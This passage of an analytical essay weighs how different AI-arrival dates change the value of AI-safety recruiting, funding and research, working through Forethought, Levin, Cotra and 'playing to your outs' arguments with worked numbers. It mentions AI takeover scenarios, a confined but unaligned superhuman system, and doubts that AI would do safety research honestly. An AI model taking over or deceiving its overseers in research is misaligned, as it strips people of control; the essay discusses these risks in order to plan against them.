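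MacAskill and Taylor left out the chance of reaching a near-best future after avoiding all these failures. They set it to 1 because they had no strong view on how it varies with the date. Their results are therefore useful for comparing dates, but they do not give the full probability of a near-best future.

Taylor explained the top row in most detail, starting from the chance that a country gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. For 2027, Taylor gave the United States an 85% chance of gaining one, and a 22% risk of a coup if it did. China had a 10% chance, and about a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it succeeded. The combined risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% chance of avoiding that outcome shown in the table. For 2045, Taylor's coup risk for the United States is lower, at 7%, but China's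 chance of dominance is 50%, so most of the risk comes from China.

Taylor's printed figure of 0.14 for 2045 is wrong, because the four probabilities (75%, 95%, 55% and 40%) multiply to about 0.16. Forethought used 0.14 to conclude that a future after automation in 2035 is worth 1.93 times as much as one after automation in 2045. Taylor's probabilities give a ratio of about 1.75, and MacAskill's printed results give 1.58. The error does not change Taylor's ranking of the dates, in which 2035 is highest and 2045 is lowest.

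Suppose a researcher choosing between 2027 and 2035 could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if automation came in 2035. To do as much good if it came in 2027, the researcher would have to cut the risk by 1.29 points on Taylor's printed figures (0.27 ÷ 0.21) or 1.54 points on MacAskill's (0.068 ÷ 0.044). These thresholds treat the two dates as equally likely. For someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the thresholds double to about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

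### How firm the estimate is

Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the two least certain rows, good-enough values and successful reflection. If both were as likely in 2027 as in 2035, the ratios would fall to 1.04 and 1.06. Taylor called these probabilities "illegible guesses", meaning that others couldn't follow the reasoning behind them, and MacAskill was especially unsure about reflection. The chance of extreme concentration of power, defined as rule by fewer than 20 people, makes little difference. Concentration among a slightly larger group matters more, because both Taylor and MacAskill expected a group of 100 or so to be less likely to include people with good values.

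The low figures for 2045 depend heavily on the balance between China and the United States continuing to shift after 2035. If that balance and the last two probabilities in Taylor's column stayed at their 2035 levels, Taylor's result for 2045 would be about 0.28, the same as for 2035. Someone who expects the United States to keep its lead therefore has much less reason to think a late future would be worse, although Taylor also worried that AI would distort people's values more on long timelines.

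The estimate also relies on a moral view that many readers will reject, that a future short of near-best is worth almost nothing. On that view, small changes in the chance of reaching a near-best future matter a great deal. But if an ordinary good future, with people free and safe, is worth half as much as the best one, and we treat every future without a takeover as at least that good, Taylor's 0.21 and 0.27 become 0.605 and 0.635. Their ratio falls from 1.29 to 1.05, and MacAskill's falls to 1.02. On this second view, when AI arrives hardly affects the value of preventing a takeover.

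MacAskill's low figures explain why he cares so much about improving the futures in which humanity survives, the subject of his *Better Futures* essays. Forethought's *Our research* describes this approach as complementing work to prevent catastrophes. If those futures have a value of 0.044 and the chance of avoiding a takeover is 90%, raising their value by 0.01 does about 20 times as much good as cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point. This calculation does not show whether anyone could raise the value by that much.

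MacAskill and Taylor warn readers not to trust the ranking. Before doing the exercise, they expected the longest timelines to lead to the best futures, because a fast arrival seemed chaotic. Afterwards they were unsure, mainly because they had underestimated how much China's growing influence mattered. They could easily have ranked short timelines first if they had used a slightly different model or made the same estimates on another day. They think the main lesson is that planners should consider the value of the future as well as the risk of takeover.

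### What labour should aim at

Forethought concludes that effort to reduce takeover risk has the most leverage if AI research is automated within two to ten years. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should lean towards the early end of that range. MacAskill and Taylor think such people could plausibly remove enough extra risk in 2027 to meet the thresholds of 1.29 and 1.54.

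In the updated version of Cotton-Barratt's model, effort has between 4.5 and 15 times as much leverage if AI arrives in 2028 as it does if AI arrives in 2038. Dividing by 1.54 reduces those figures to about 3 and 10. Unless the model is badly wrong about neglectedness, a somewhat better future in the 2030s is too small an advantage to justify redirecting people who can do useful work now.

MacAskill and Taylor argue that people working on the quality of the future should lean towards scenarios where AI arrives in more than ten years, perhaps in 2045. This work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, and humanity is more likely to avoid one if AI arrives later. They are unsure whether the work would improve the future by more or less in that case, so they base their recommendation on the chance of survival.

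That is a weak basis for such a large shift. If the risk of takeover falls from 20% in an early scenario to 5% in a late one, the chance of survival rises from 80% to 95%, which makes the same improvement worth only 1.19 times as much. Even a modest loss of influence over AI developers could cancel that gain. The shift would be easier to justify for someone who thinks early arrival is very dangerous, because a fall in risk from 60% to 20% would double the value of the work.

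Most of the published replies still favour short timelines. In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the counterargument that much of the field's work should go into better futures, and that longer timelines may offer more leverage there. He accepted neither claim but was very uncertain. Delaney, who commented on a draft of the note, listed better futures among the reasons to plan for later arrival but still judged the reasons to plan for earlier arrival "a bit stronger". One forum reader instead thought social pressures had led the community to neglect medium and long timelines.

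### What money should aim at

MacAskill and Taylor advise funders to plan for AI research being automated closer to 2035. If it is automated by the end of 2027, a shortage of people will probably limit AI safety work more than a shortage of money. The field would struggle to use tens of billions of dollars by then, many times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. A donor whose money would sit unused in 2027 can do more with it in 2035, even if each researcher would do more good in 2027.

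This advice applies to large sums. A donor with $100,000 can pay for a researcher who is ready to start, without waiting for the field to grow. MacAskill has since made a similar distinction. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss keeping most philanthropic money until AI is rapidly improving itself. By then, investments could plausibly have grown 10 to 100 times, and AI workers would remove the difficulty of hiring. The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

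In August 2026, the charitable funding platform Manifund published a reply titled *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to the reply, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thought the share should be 30–50%.

Manifund's main objection to waiting is that other donors will also get richer, including those who cannot yet sell their shares in AI companies. In its example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all funding. If the donor waits until that money has grown tenfold, the other donors' shares will have grown tenfold too, and the new donors could be giving $1 trillion a year. The first donor's $10 billion would then be about 1% of the total.

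The fall from 50% to 1% comes from new donors, since equal growth in everyone's investments would leave the shares unchanged. Even if Manifund overestimated the new donors' giving tenfold, the share of a donor who waited would still fall below 10%. But a falling share matters less if AI workers make it possible to use far more money without running out of good projects, as MacAskill expects.

Manifund also doubts that money saved for later can replace years of experience. Organisations have to work out what to do and earn trust, and donors learn from seeing which grants succeed. MacAskill, too, worries that his plan might fail if learning to give well takes real-world time that AI labour can't shorten. A forum reader gave the example of preparing for nuclear winter, where people would have to grow plants under simulated conditions and build pilot factories well before the danger became acute.

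Mowshowitz was harsher, calling MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argued that by the time donors spent the money, humanity would either have lost or be winning with plenty of funding. Another reader traced the disagreement to the difference between takeover impact and trajectory impact. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive should spend before the dangerous period, but someone who thinks survival could lead to anything from a mediocre future to a superb one may still be able to influence a great deal during it.

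For movement-builders, the two sides are closer than the figures of 5% and 30–50% suggest. Manifund quotes MacAskill as expecting that the best use of money now will often be spending that lets donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Examples would include training grantmakers and founding organisations that can grow quickly. Manifund thinks this category covers much of what donors would support anyway, so it would count ordinary grants to young organisations as preparation. MacAskill would apparently count fewer of them. Manifund's business is distributing donations, so it has an interest in the broader definition.

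### Students, junior politicians and China

Outreach to school and university students is one of Forethought's main examples of work that is more valuable if AI arrives later. It is much less valuable if AI research is automated in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045. First-year undergraduates recruited in late 2026 could have worked for five years by the end of 2035.

The estimate of the future's value does little to strengthen the case for outreach. At the highest threshold in the earlier comparison, outreach had to do 16 times as much good as funding researchers. If the later worlds are around 2035, and their futures are worth 1.29 or 1.54 times as much, that threshold falls to about 12.6 or 10.7. But the mentoring example reached 12 researcher-years only if AI took 15 years to arrive, until around 2041. By then the estimated value is falling toward the 2045 figures, so most or all of the extra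 value has gone.

A reader of Delaney's essay objected more generally that if AI is far off, people can do most of the necessary work later, so they should do the urgent work now and turn to long timelines if they get the chance. This is a good reason not to spend 2027 writing detailed regulations for 2045, but it is less persuasive as a reason to put off student outreach, because nobody can compress ten years of training and promotion into the final two. MacAskill and Taylor make the same exception for long-term work that would suffer from delay.

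Support for junior politicians also takes years to have its full effect. Someone who wins a seat in a state legislature in 2028 might reach Congress by 2034, which is in time for automation in 2035 but far too late for 2027. Backing candidates for state or junior national office is therefore more valuable on the two later timelines, although a state legislator who can vote on AI laws has some influence straight away. A donor concerned only about the next two years would do better to support people who already hold senior posts.

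An AI safety community in China would take a long time to build, and China's attitude to safety is more likely to matter if AI arrives late. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage at 10% in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. Much of the work would be persuasion, since according to Astral Codex Ten, Chinese strategists do not really believe in superintelligence or self-improving AI. Western movement-builders also have few contacts in China, so they would probably have to begin by finding and supporting Chinese researchers who already take the risks seriously. If movement-builders wait until China takes the lead, those researchers will have little time to gain influence over its AI projects.

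## When the chance to influence the outcome ends

The mentoring example counted a recruit's work only up to the day AI arrives. Most of the comparisons between outreach and research also assume that a student who is ready in 2030 is no use if AI arrives in 2029. But people may lose their influence years before AI arrives, because companies and governments have already committed to a course, or many of the most important decisions may come afterward, when the student could still affect them. The point at which influence ends may also differ by occupation, since AI that does research better than people would make a human researcher's work less valuable, but not necessarily a legislator's.

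### Influence lost before AI arrives

Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date that matters for planning is the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much. Kokotajlo imagines a company that has safely confined a superhuman system but doesn't know how to align it, while rivals are about to build and release their own. There is no time to convince the rivals, so the outcome is settled even if the takeover takes years. Weaker AI could have a similar effect by making so much money that nobody can win political support for slowing down. Persuasion tools could make public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects stop listening to warnings.

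An early point of no return makes slow recruiting less valuable. If influence ends two years before AI arrives and AI takes five years, the recruit in the mentoring example, who needs three years to become productive, contributes no useful researcher-years instead of two. The year of research still counts in full. If AI takes only two years, the research also comes too late. Across all three arrival dates, the expected yield falls from 5.4 to 4 for mentoring and from 1 to 0.7 for research. Mentoring keeps its lead only because AI might take 15 years.

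But fast political organising becomes more valuable. In Kokotajlo's scenario where AI's profits block a slowdown, the people trying to reduce AI risk wish they had built a political movement earlier, when there was less opposition.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives more examples of opportunities that close early. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. They are also likely to make major agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

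Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, so both could gain by agreeing in advance to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, that country no longer has a reason to agree to share.

Machine-learning researchers could lose their influence sooner still. They can now refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, and Forethought suggests that they form a "union of concerned computer scientists" to do this together. Threatening to refuse will have much less effect once AI can do their jobs. If Lifland and colleagues are right that automated researchers will outdo the best human teams in 2027, anyone who wants to organise such a union has about a year.

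Different people reach the point of no return at different times. A researcher's threat to resign may have no effect while a senator's vote still matters. Kokotajlo also allows that people could lose influence gradually over several years, and that the loss may have begun long ago.

### Decisions made over many years

In *Timelines to what?*, the Multiplier post with the master's degree example, Levin replaces the idea of a deadline with what he calls decision importance, the share of important decisions about AI that falls in a given period. People have probably made some of the most important decisions already. They will make others shortly before or after someone builds a system that could cause human extinction. If humanity survives that period, it will still have to decide how to use AI to improve, secure or expand civilisation.

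Greenblatt's estimates show how much a forecast of when influence ends can differ from a forecast of what AI can do. His median date for full automation of AI research was March 2031, but he put only 40% of decision importance before 2033. If importance is spread evenly within each of Levin's periods, the halfway point is the end of 2034, nearly four years after the median date for automation.

This is good news for people still in training. Only 15% of decision importance falls before 2029, so a recruit who starts work that January could influence decisions that account for the other 85%. One who starts in January 2033 could influence 60%, and one who starts in January 2037, 40%. The last two figures would be much lower in a forecast that treats the arrival of AI as a deadline.

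Greenblatt's shares also depend on policy. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and co-authors, proposes a way to delay superintelligence, which Kokotajlo explained on a Lawfare podcast. If governments adopted the plan, they would make many of the key decisions later than the shares suggest, and today's students would have more time to prepare. A movement that wins a delay therefore also makes its slower recruiting more valuable.

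### How much depends on the multipliers

Most of this good news disappears when Levin adjusts for the greater leverage of early effort, which he considers more neglected and easier to aim. In Multiplier, he says he adapted his leverage multipliers "crudely" from a survey inside Coefficient Giving, and he finds the case for higher ratios about as good as the case for lower ones.

Milder multipliers, which move each of Levin's figures towards 1, give quite different weights:

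| Period | No adjustment | Levin's multipliers (3, 1, 1, 1/3) | Milder multipliers (1.5, 1, 1, 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 28% |

The weights in the last column come from multiplying each share by its milder figure, which gives 22.5, 25, 20 and 26.7, and dividing each product by their total of 94.2. The period before 2029 now has less weight than 2029–2032 or the years after 2036. A recruit who starts work in January 2029 misses 44% of the weighted importance on Levin's figures but only 24% on the milder ones. The strong lean towards the earliest period therefore depends on guessed multipliers.

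The next two years still matter more than any other two, though. For someone choosing in January 2027, the first period lasts two years and the second lasts four. Even with the milder multipliers, each year before 2029 has about 1.8 times the weight of a year in 2029–2032, and on Levin's figures it has 3.6 times.

Levin's verdict on the master's degree is sturdier than his weights. Let *m* be the multiplier for work before 2029 and *g* the boost from the degree. By the end of 2036, someone who starts work at once scores 15*m* + 45 points, and someone who takes the degree first scores 45 × (1 + *g*). The degree is better when

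*g > m ÷ 3*

With Levin's multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness. With 1.5, it would have to add 50%. Levin assumes that it adds 40%, which is too little in both cases, although in the second case the scores are close, at 67.5 without the degree and 63 with it.

The score is so close that other assumptions can reverse it, such as Levin's assumption that the degree makes no difference after 2036. With the milder multipliers, a lasting 17% boost to the graduate's effectiveness after 2036 would make the degree worthwhile. With Levin's own multipliers, the degree would have to make the graduate about three times as effective after 2036.

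Some of the 15% may also be in the past. If people have already made a third of the important decisions that fall before 2029, missing the next two years matters less, and the degree comes out ahead by 63 to 60 on the milder figures. On Levin's figures it is still behind, by 63 to 75.

Another reason to doubt a multiplier as high as 3 is that the arguments for it are mostly about worlds where AI arrives early, but Levin applies it to every decision made before 2029, including those in worlds where AI arrives in 2040. A law passed in 2028 may be just as neglected in those later worlds, but its drafters can't foresee the technology nearly as well, so only part of the argument for extra leverage applies.

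Levin doesn't conclude that nobody should invest in later periods. He isn't sure that the field's present allocation is far from the one his weights imply, and he points out that a degree is a fairly flexible investment. Later work is less neglected, which counts against both a degree and research aimed at long timelines. But the researchers also have to guess what AI development will look like, while a graduate can wait and see. Recruiting people with general skills has the same advantage.

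### When AI does the research

Effort can also lose its value because AI does the same work faster. Forethought gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, human searchers make a difference only until it does, because AI's results will then far exceed theirs. A student who trains for three years to run alignment experiments could be in the same position.

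Cotra called this period "crunch time" in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. The leading companies plan to use AI to make later AI safe. Cotra thought the most likely reason for this plan to fail was that the companies would not redirect enough of their AI to safety work, because they would be under great pressure to stay ahead of competitors. A company with AI equivalent to 100,000 very capable human workers might assign only 100 of them to safety. According to Wiblin, none of the companies had made a quantitative commitment about this share when the interview appeared.

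On Cotra's illustrative numbers, someone who persuaded one company to raise that share from 0.1% to 1% would add the equivalent of 900 safety workers. The whole field had about 600 technical researchers in 2025. A regulator, a board member or a trusted safety lead might therefore matter far more than an extra researcher.

Human researchers could also become more valuable for a time. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two simple models. In the additive model, the work of people and AI adds up, and AI does more of it, so one more person makes little difference. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the work of AI researchers, and the post suggests that expertise gained today could be worth ten times as much later.

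Which model applies depends on what is in short supply. Suppose each supervisor can check the work of ten AI researchers. If a laboratory has the computing power to run 1,000 of them but only 50 supervisors, a new supervisor lets it use ten more. If it already has 100 supervisors, the next one adds almost nothing. The advantage of adding supervisors also ends once AI can supervise as well as people do, so a recruit would have to be ready before then.

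Cotra expected AI to improve fastest at work with quick feedback, such as coding, and more slowly at moral philosophy, negotiation, policy design or running an organisation for a year. People should therefore specialise now in what AI will be slow to do. Cotra's example was stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, which takes a long time however good the plan is. A training programme should therefore favour managers, policy specialists and founders over people who would mostly write code.

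### Handing unfinished research to AI

A researcher whose project needs twenty years may still have a reason to start it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 forum post, argues that a half-finished research agenda can guide future AI researchers. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about which directions are promising. The argument applies most to theoretical subjects with little immediate use, such as decision theory, and it holds even if there is no chance of long timelines.

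One reply pointed out that somebody has to want the AI to do the work. If the heads of the AI companies control the best systems and don't respect a line of research, perhaps nobody will ever continue it. Researchers should then put more effort into building credibility and gaining the credentials and contacts that would get them hired to supervise AI. They should also postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap.

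Another reader thought company leaders would matter much less, because several companies were close to the frontier and outside researchers could direct the AI themselves if even one company kept selling access. But companies might reserve computing power for their own research once that research sped up. Progress might also accelerate until a 90-day lag meant a huge difference in ability. In the interview, Cotra expected outsiders to be able to buy AI labour at the start of crunch time but was very unsure what would follow.

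The harshest practical criticism was that theory takes time away from testing current systems or working on policy. For that reason, one reader guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about a tenth as useful. A mistaken agenda could even do harm by giving later AI researchers a bad starting point. The reader added that people who already work on theory have an obvious motive to believe the argument. Others doubted that anyone could trust AI to do the research honestly.

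The argument is strongest for work that AI cannot speed up. A reader who follows research on ageing noted that much of it consists of recording very slow processes, and that AI will make faster progress if people have already collected years of data. The argument is weaker for theory, because AI that can finish a twenty-year agenda in months could probably redo the first two years in days. Knowing which question to ask and how to recognise a good answer remains valuable.

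### What a movement can hand over

A half-built movement can't be continued in the same way, because even if AI can write a curriculum and perhaps teach it, people need time to learn, earn trust and win office. Forethought lists human training among the preparations that may have to start years ahead, because people who stay in charge after superintelligence will still draw on what they already know. Terms of office also last years, so early action can affect who is in power during the transition, which is hard to change once the transition begins.

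Recruits in such posts could be useful well after AI arrives. Suppose AI arrives in two years and people keep some influence for five years after that. The recruit in the mentoring example, who is ready after three years, then has four years of work ahead instead of none. If each of those years is worth at least a quarter of a year's work before AI arrives, mentoring does as well as research even on this short timeline. A legislator or senior grantmaker might meet that standard, but a junior researcher whose work AI can do better probably would not.

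Funders will need experienced people for the same reason. Cotra said that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went on human salaries, but most of it might go on AI labour within a few years. A junior employee usually proposed each grant, which then went up through as many as four layers of staff. Nobody would trust a junior recruit to commit a billion dollars to AI labour. Cotra also worried that AI might become very good at technical research but remain poor at grantmaking. People who already have the judgement and authority to make such decisions would then be scarce.

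Public support may be harder to carry over. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* traces much of ordinary people's power to their labour. Governments have had reason to educate people and grant them freedoms because a strong state needed skilled workers, and they must take strikes seriously because strikes hurt the economy. If AI can run both the economy and the army, a government could ignore its citizens without becoming weaker. Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* makes a similar argument about wages and the 40-hour week, which workers won because employers needed their labour.

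Votes may remain effective for longer than strikes. The essay on capital suggests that politics may be among the occupations least affected by AI, because most people want human politicians and politicians make the rules. It calls democracy the best thing in humanity's favour, but only about 13% of people live in liberal democracies.

Workers probably won't lose their bargaining power as soon as AI can replace them. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that it will take less than three years to get from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. If that is right, a large movement could still threaten to strike or withhold its votes for some years after AI becomes able to do most knowledge work. But even a deliberate slowdown would not preserve this power indefinitely. According to Rodriguez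 and Cox, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s under Kokotajlo's slowdown plan.

A movement that expects its supporters to lose bargaining power should use their support to secure laws, treaties and institutions while politicians still need those supporters. Such measures can outlast the pressure that created them, as the Outer Space Treaty has, but only while the people who control the most powerful AI continue to obey them.

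## Playing to your outs: planning for the worlds that can still be won

If AI overtakes human researchers within two years, most of what a movement does now may come too late. Some people conclude that they should ignore that scenario and plan for later arrival, while others think it is the only scenario worth working on. Both sides can appeal to "playing to your outs", a rule that losing card players use, which is to plan for the cases in which they can still win.

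### From a card game to AI safety

In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card that could still win a game the player is otherwise about to lose. Suppose a player will lose in two turns unless they draw one of two copies of a particular card, and both copies are among the 40 cards left in their deck. With two draws, the chance of finding one is about 10%. It is better to spend those turns making sure the card wins the game if it comes, because limiting the damage would only make the defeat narrower.

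The idea became popular in AI safety in April 2022, as a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on AI risk. On 1 April he published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should try to die with a little more dignity. The title was a joke, but most of the post was serious.

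Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and each doubling of the odds adds one "bit" of dignity. A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.002% adds one bit, even though survival remains very unlikely. This gave people a goal they could make progress on without having to believe they would succeed.

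Ladish replied to Yudkowsky's post within nine days, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He accepted Yudkowsky's strategy for the sake of argument but found the name depressing, because it suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. In a conversation about the post, Eli Rose had mentioned how Magic players behave when they are far behind. A good player knows that most of the ways the game could go end in defeat, but keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over.

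The choice of name matters in practice for a movement that needs recruits. A final-year student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology replied to Yudkowsky that the post had persuaded two of three friends not to work on AI safety. Another reader said it had convinced them to try to solve alignment. Ladish had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation after repeatedly hearing that every plan would fail. These anecdotes suggest that the same bleak forecast can attract some people and drive others away.

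### The sound and unsound versions

The card player is right to ignore the 90% of games in which the card never comes, because nothing they do can change the result. The equivalent for AI safety is to weight each possible world by its probability times its leverage, so a world in which no effort helps gets no weight, however likely it is.

The unsound version also starts with someone deciding that only a convenient world is worth planning for, but they then forget how likely that world is and act as if they lived in it. A Magic player who did this might bet their savings on drawing the card they need. In his post, Yudkowsky attacks people who reason that they may as well believe an assumption because everyone is doomed if it is false.

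Log odds can also mislead people when they compare worlds. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and the chance of survival is 1% in one and 50% in the other. A project that doubles the odds of survival would raise the chance to about 2% in the first world or 67% in the second. Both gains equal one bit of log odds, but the second adds about 17 times as much to the overall chance of survival. Planners should therefore compare gains in percentage points when they choose between timelines.

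The analogy also fails because all defeats in a card game are equal, while some AI catastrophes would be much worse than others. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that the less hope people have of winning, the more they should work on making failure less terrible. People who plan only to maximize their chance of winning would neglect that work.

### The same rule, opposite plans

One way to apply the rule is to treat short timelines as lost and build for long ones. *FAQ*, a post from August 2026, applies the rule this way to defend "reprogenetics", or selecting or editing the genes of future children, in the hope that some of them will grow up intelligent enough to solve alignment or find another way to avoid disaster. The post defines AGI as a system likely to take over the world soon after someone creates it. It argues that if AGI is five years away, there are few outs unless alignment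 is easy.

The post concedes that reprogenetics would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years, but calculates that it could still be worth pursuing. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that AGI arrives, provided it hasn't arrived already. If extra effort makes the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, it removes the risk that AGI arrives in between:

*0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5%*

At 10% a year, the gain is about 1%, which would still be a large return for one field.

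Those figures are based on the assumptions that reprogenetics would certainly make the world safe, that AGI would otherwise certainly destroy it, and that a project brings reprogenetics forward by ten years. If reprogenetics instead has a one-in-five chance of working and the project brings it forward by one year, the 5% falls to about 0.13%.

The result depends even more on the forecast. If AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within two years and the yearly chance stayed constant, the chance that it still hadn't arrived after 40 years would be about one in a million. But forecasters give late dates much more weight than that. Kokotajlo's spring forecast put at least 10% on dates after 2050, and for someone who shares it, nearly all the value of a 40-year plan comes from those late dates. Student outreach produces results much sooner, so its value depends much less on them.

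Slowing AI down would not remove the need for long-term work. *New cause area*, another post in favour of raising human intelligence, calls a pause the top priority but says humanity would still need a long-term out. The FAQ post compares a pause to bailing water from a leaking boat, which helps only if somebody is also patching the hull. If there is only one long-term out, reaching it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

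People can also use the rule to defend the opposite plan, which is to act now because others will handle the risk if AI arrives late. Forethought expects the world to be more likely to handle takeover risk without today's movement if AI arrives late. The extreme version of this argument is that today's movement can change the outcome only if AI arrives soon. On that view, an experienced researcher should work on current systems, and a funder should stop paying for anything that takes ten years.

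*Success without dignity*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that there is a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. This gives some support to the idea that worlds where AI arrives late can still be won, but the argument also applies to worlds where it arrives soon. If a modest effort could be enough there too, that weakens the case for writing off short timelines.

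The same prediction can support both plans. Ord told Wiblin that a longer wait makes it more likely that governments, alone or together, will take the lead in AI from private companies. If many people have lost their jobs by then, politicians could win elections by promising to slow AI. Someone who wants to act now can argue that governments will therefore step in anyway. Someone who favours patient growth can reply that a government that suddenly wants to slow AI in 2036 will need people who know how to do it, and somebody has to train them first.

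The difficulty of alignment matters as much as the date AGI arrives. A person who thinks current methods need only a few more years of work can see several outs before 2029. The FAQ post identifies few because it assumes alignment is harder than almost anything people have attempted. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* calls for work on worlds where AGI comes in 20 or 50 years, as well as work on the next ten.

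### An invented example

Some invented numbers show how easily the conclusion can change. Short timelines have a probability of 0.6, and if they are real, a year of urgent work would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Long timelines have a probability of 0.4, and if they are real, a year of patient work would cut the risk by 0.5 points. Each kind of work helps only on its own timeline.

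This pessimism about short timelines could be wrong. There may be a 20% chance that the problem is tractable, for instance because a simple monitoring method works and the companies would adopt it. If so, urgent work would cut the risk by 2 points. On average, it would then cut the risk under short timelines by 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.48 points.

| Work | Probability of its timeline | Cut in risk on that timeline | Expected cut |
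|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.4 | 0.5 points | 0.20 points |
| Urgent, if short timelines are nearly hopeless | 0.6 | 0.1 points | 0.06 points |
| Urgent, with a 20% chance that they are tractable | 0.6 | 0.48 points | 0.29 points |

Patient work is worth more than three times as much as urgent work on the first estimate, but less than urgent work on the second. On the second estimate, about five-sixths of the value of urgent work comes from a world in which timelines are short and the problem is tractable, which has a probability of only 12%. Planning for that world is sound because the calculation already includes its low probability.

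Someone using the unsound version would compare 2 points with 0.5 and choose urgent work, however unlikely the problem was to be tractable. If that chance were 1%, urgent work would be worth 0.07 points, about a third as much as patient work.

Urgent and patient work are equally valuable when the chance that short timelines are tractable is about 12%. Patient work is better at 10%, and urgent work is better at 15%. Nobody can estimate this chance that precisely, so two sensible people with nearly the same views could recommend opposite plans.

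If others solve the problem in the long-timeline worlds, patient work adds nothing there. The chance of that has to be much higher to change the result by itself. On the first estimate, it has to exceed 70% before urgent work comes out ahead.

Finding out whether the short-timeline problem is tractable before committing to a plan would help a great deal. If a quick investigation could settle the question, people could do urgent work in the 20% of cases where the answer was yes and patient work otherwise. The expected cut would be 0.2 × 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40 points, compared with 0.29 for choosing urgent work without knowing. No real investigation would be that fast or conclusive, but the gain supports Ladish's advice that playing to your outs may mean spending most of your time looking for them.

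### Outs nobody has thought of

Unlike a Magic player, who knows what is in the deck, nobody has a list of the ways AI could turn out well. One reader of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* thought this was the biggest weakness of the analogy. People may think something is an out when it isn't, or ruin outs they never noticed. Another reader added that one out might be that things go less badly than expected, in which case a desperate move would do worse than ordinary careful play.

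Unknown outs could easily outweigh known ones. Suppose a known plan has a 2% chance of saving the world, and a campaign would double that to 4% but also make enemies. If plans nobody has thought of yet add another 6%, and the new enemies would block half of them, the campaign lowers the total chance from 8% to 7%.

Arms control offers an example of an unexpected solution. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they were destroying nuclear bombers. In the interview, Ord describes how somebody eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half and pulling the halves apart on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks many people who call an AI treaty impossible to verify have spent less than a day on the question.

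Planners have also ruled out some approaches too quickly. A forum post on timelines in AI governance, written soon after ChatGPT's release, predicted that national policy would not have strong positive effects if AGI arrived before 2030, because public opinion would probably take more than seven years to shift far enough. Less than four years later, hundreds of scientists were calling for an international regulator and legislators were trying to suspend AI progress. These efforts may still come too late, but a movement that had given up on national policy in 2022 would have fewer people ready to help.

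Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find and admitted knowing of none. But Ladish expected that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people will have found an out and worked towards it. Ladish also thought people could already work on things an out might require. A critic replied that if the advice amounts to learning more about the state of the game, the metaphor adds nothing. A defender of Yudkowsky's version preferred to compare the work to tidying a codebase when nobody knows where the bugs are.

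For movement-builders, these views lead to much the same advice. Trained people, money and a reputation for honesty are useful for many outs, including ones that nobody has identified. But they are only useful if they exist in time, so the payoff lag matters here too.

### One assumption after another

Yudkowsky's strongest criticism is that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. They assume away each unpleasant fact they meet because the alternative is doom, and they don't keep count. He wrote that if there were a good argument for betting everything on one improbable assumption, a person could use it only once.

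Suppose a patient plan works only if AI takes at least 15 years to arrive, governments are willing to listen by then, and most of today's recruits still care. If each condition has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 2.7%. But they may not be independent. For example, a slower arrival might give governments more time to become interested, in which case 2.7% is too low. An urgent plan can need just as many favourable conditions, such as a cooperative company, an alignment method that works the first time, and a rival that doesn't rush ahead.

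In reply, Ladish distinguishes assumptions that are merely comforting from things that have to go right in any successful plan. If survival requires several unlikely successes, somebody has to work on each of them, even though the others will probably fail. In the patient plan, a project that raised the chance of governments listening from 30% to 40% would raise the chance of overall success from 2.7% to 3.6%. That gain of 0.9 points may well be worth the effort, but someone who took the other two conditions for granted would count it as ten points, about eleven times the actual gain.

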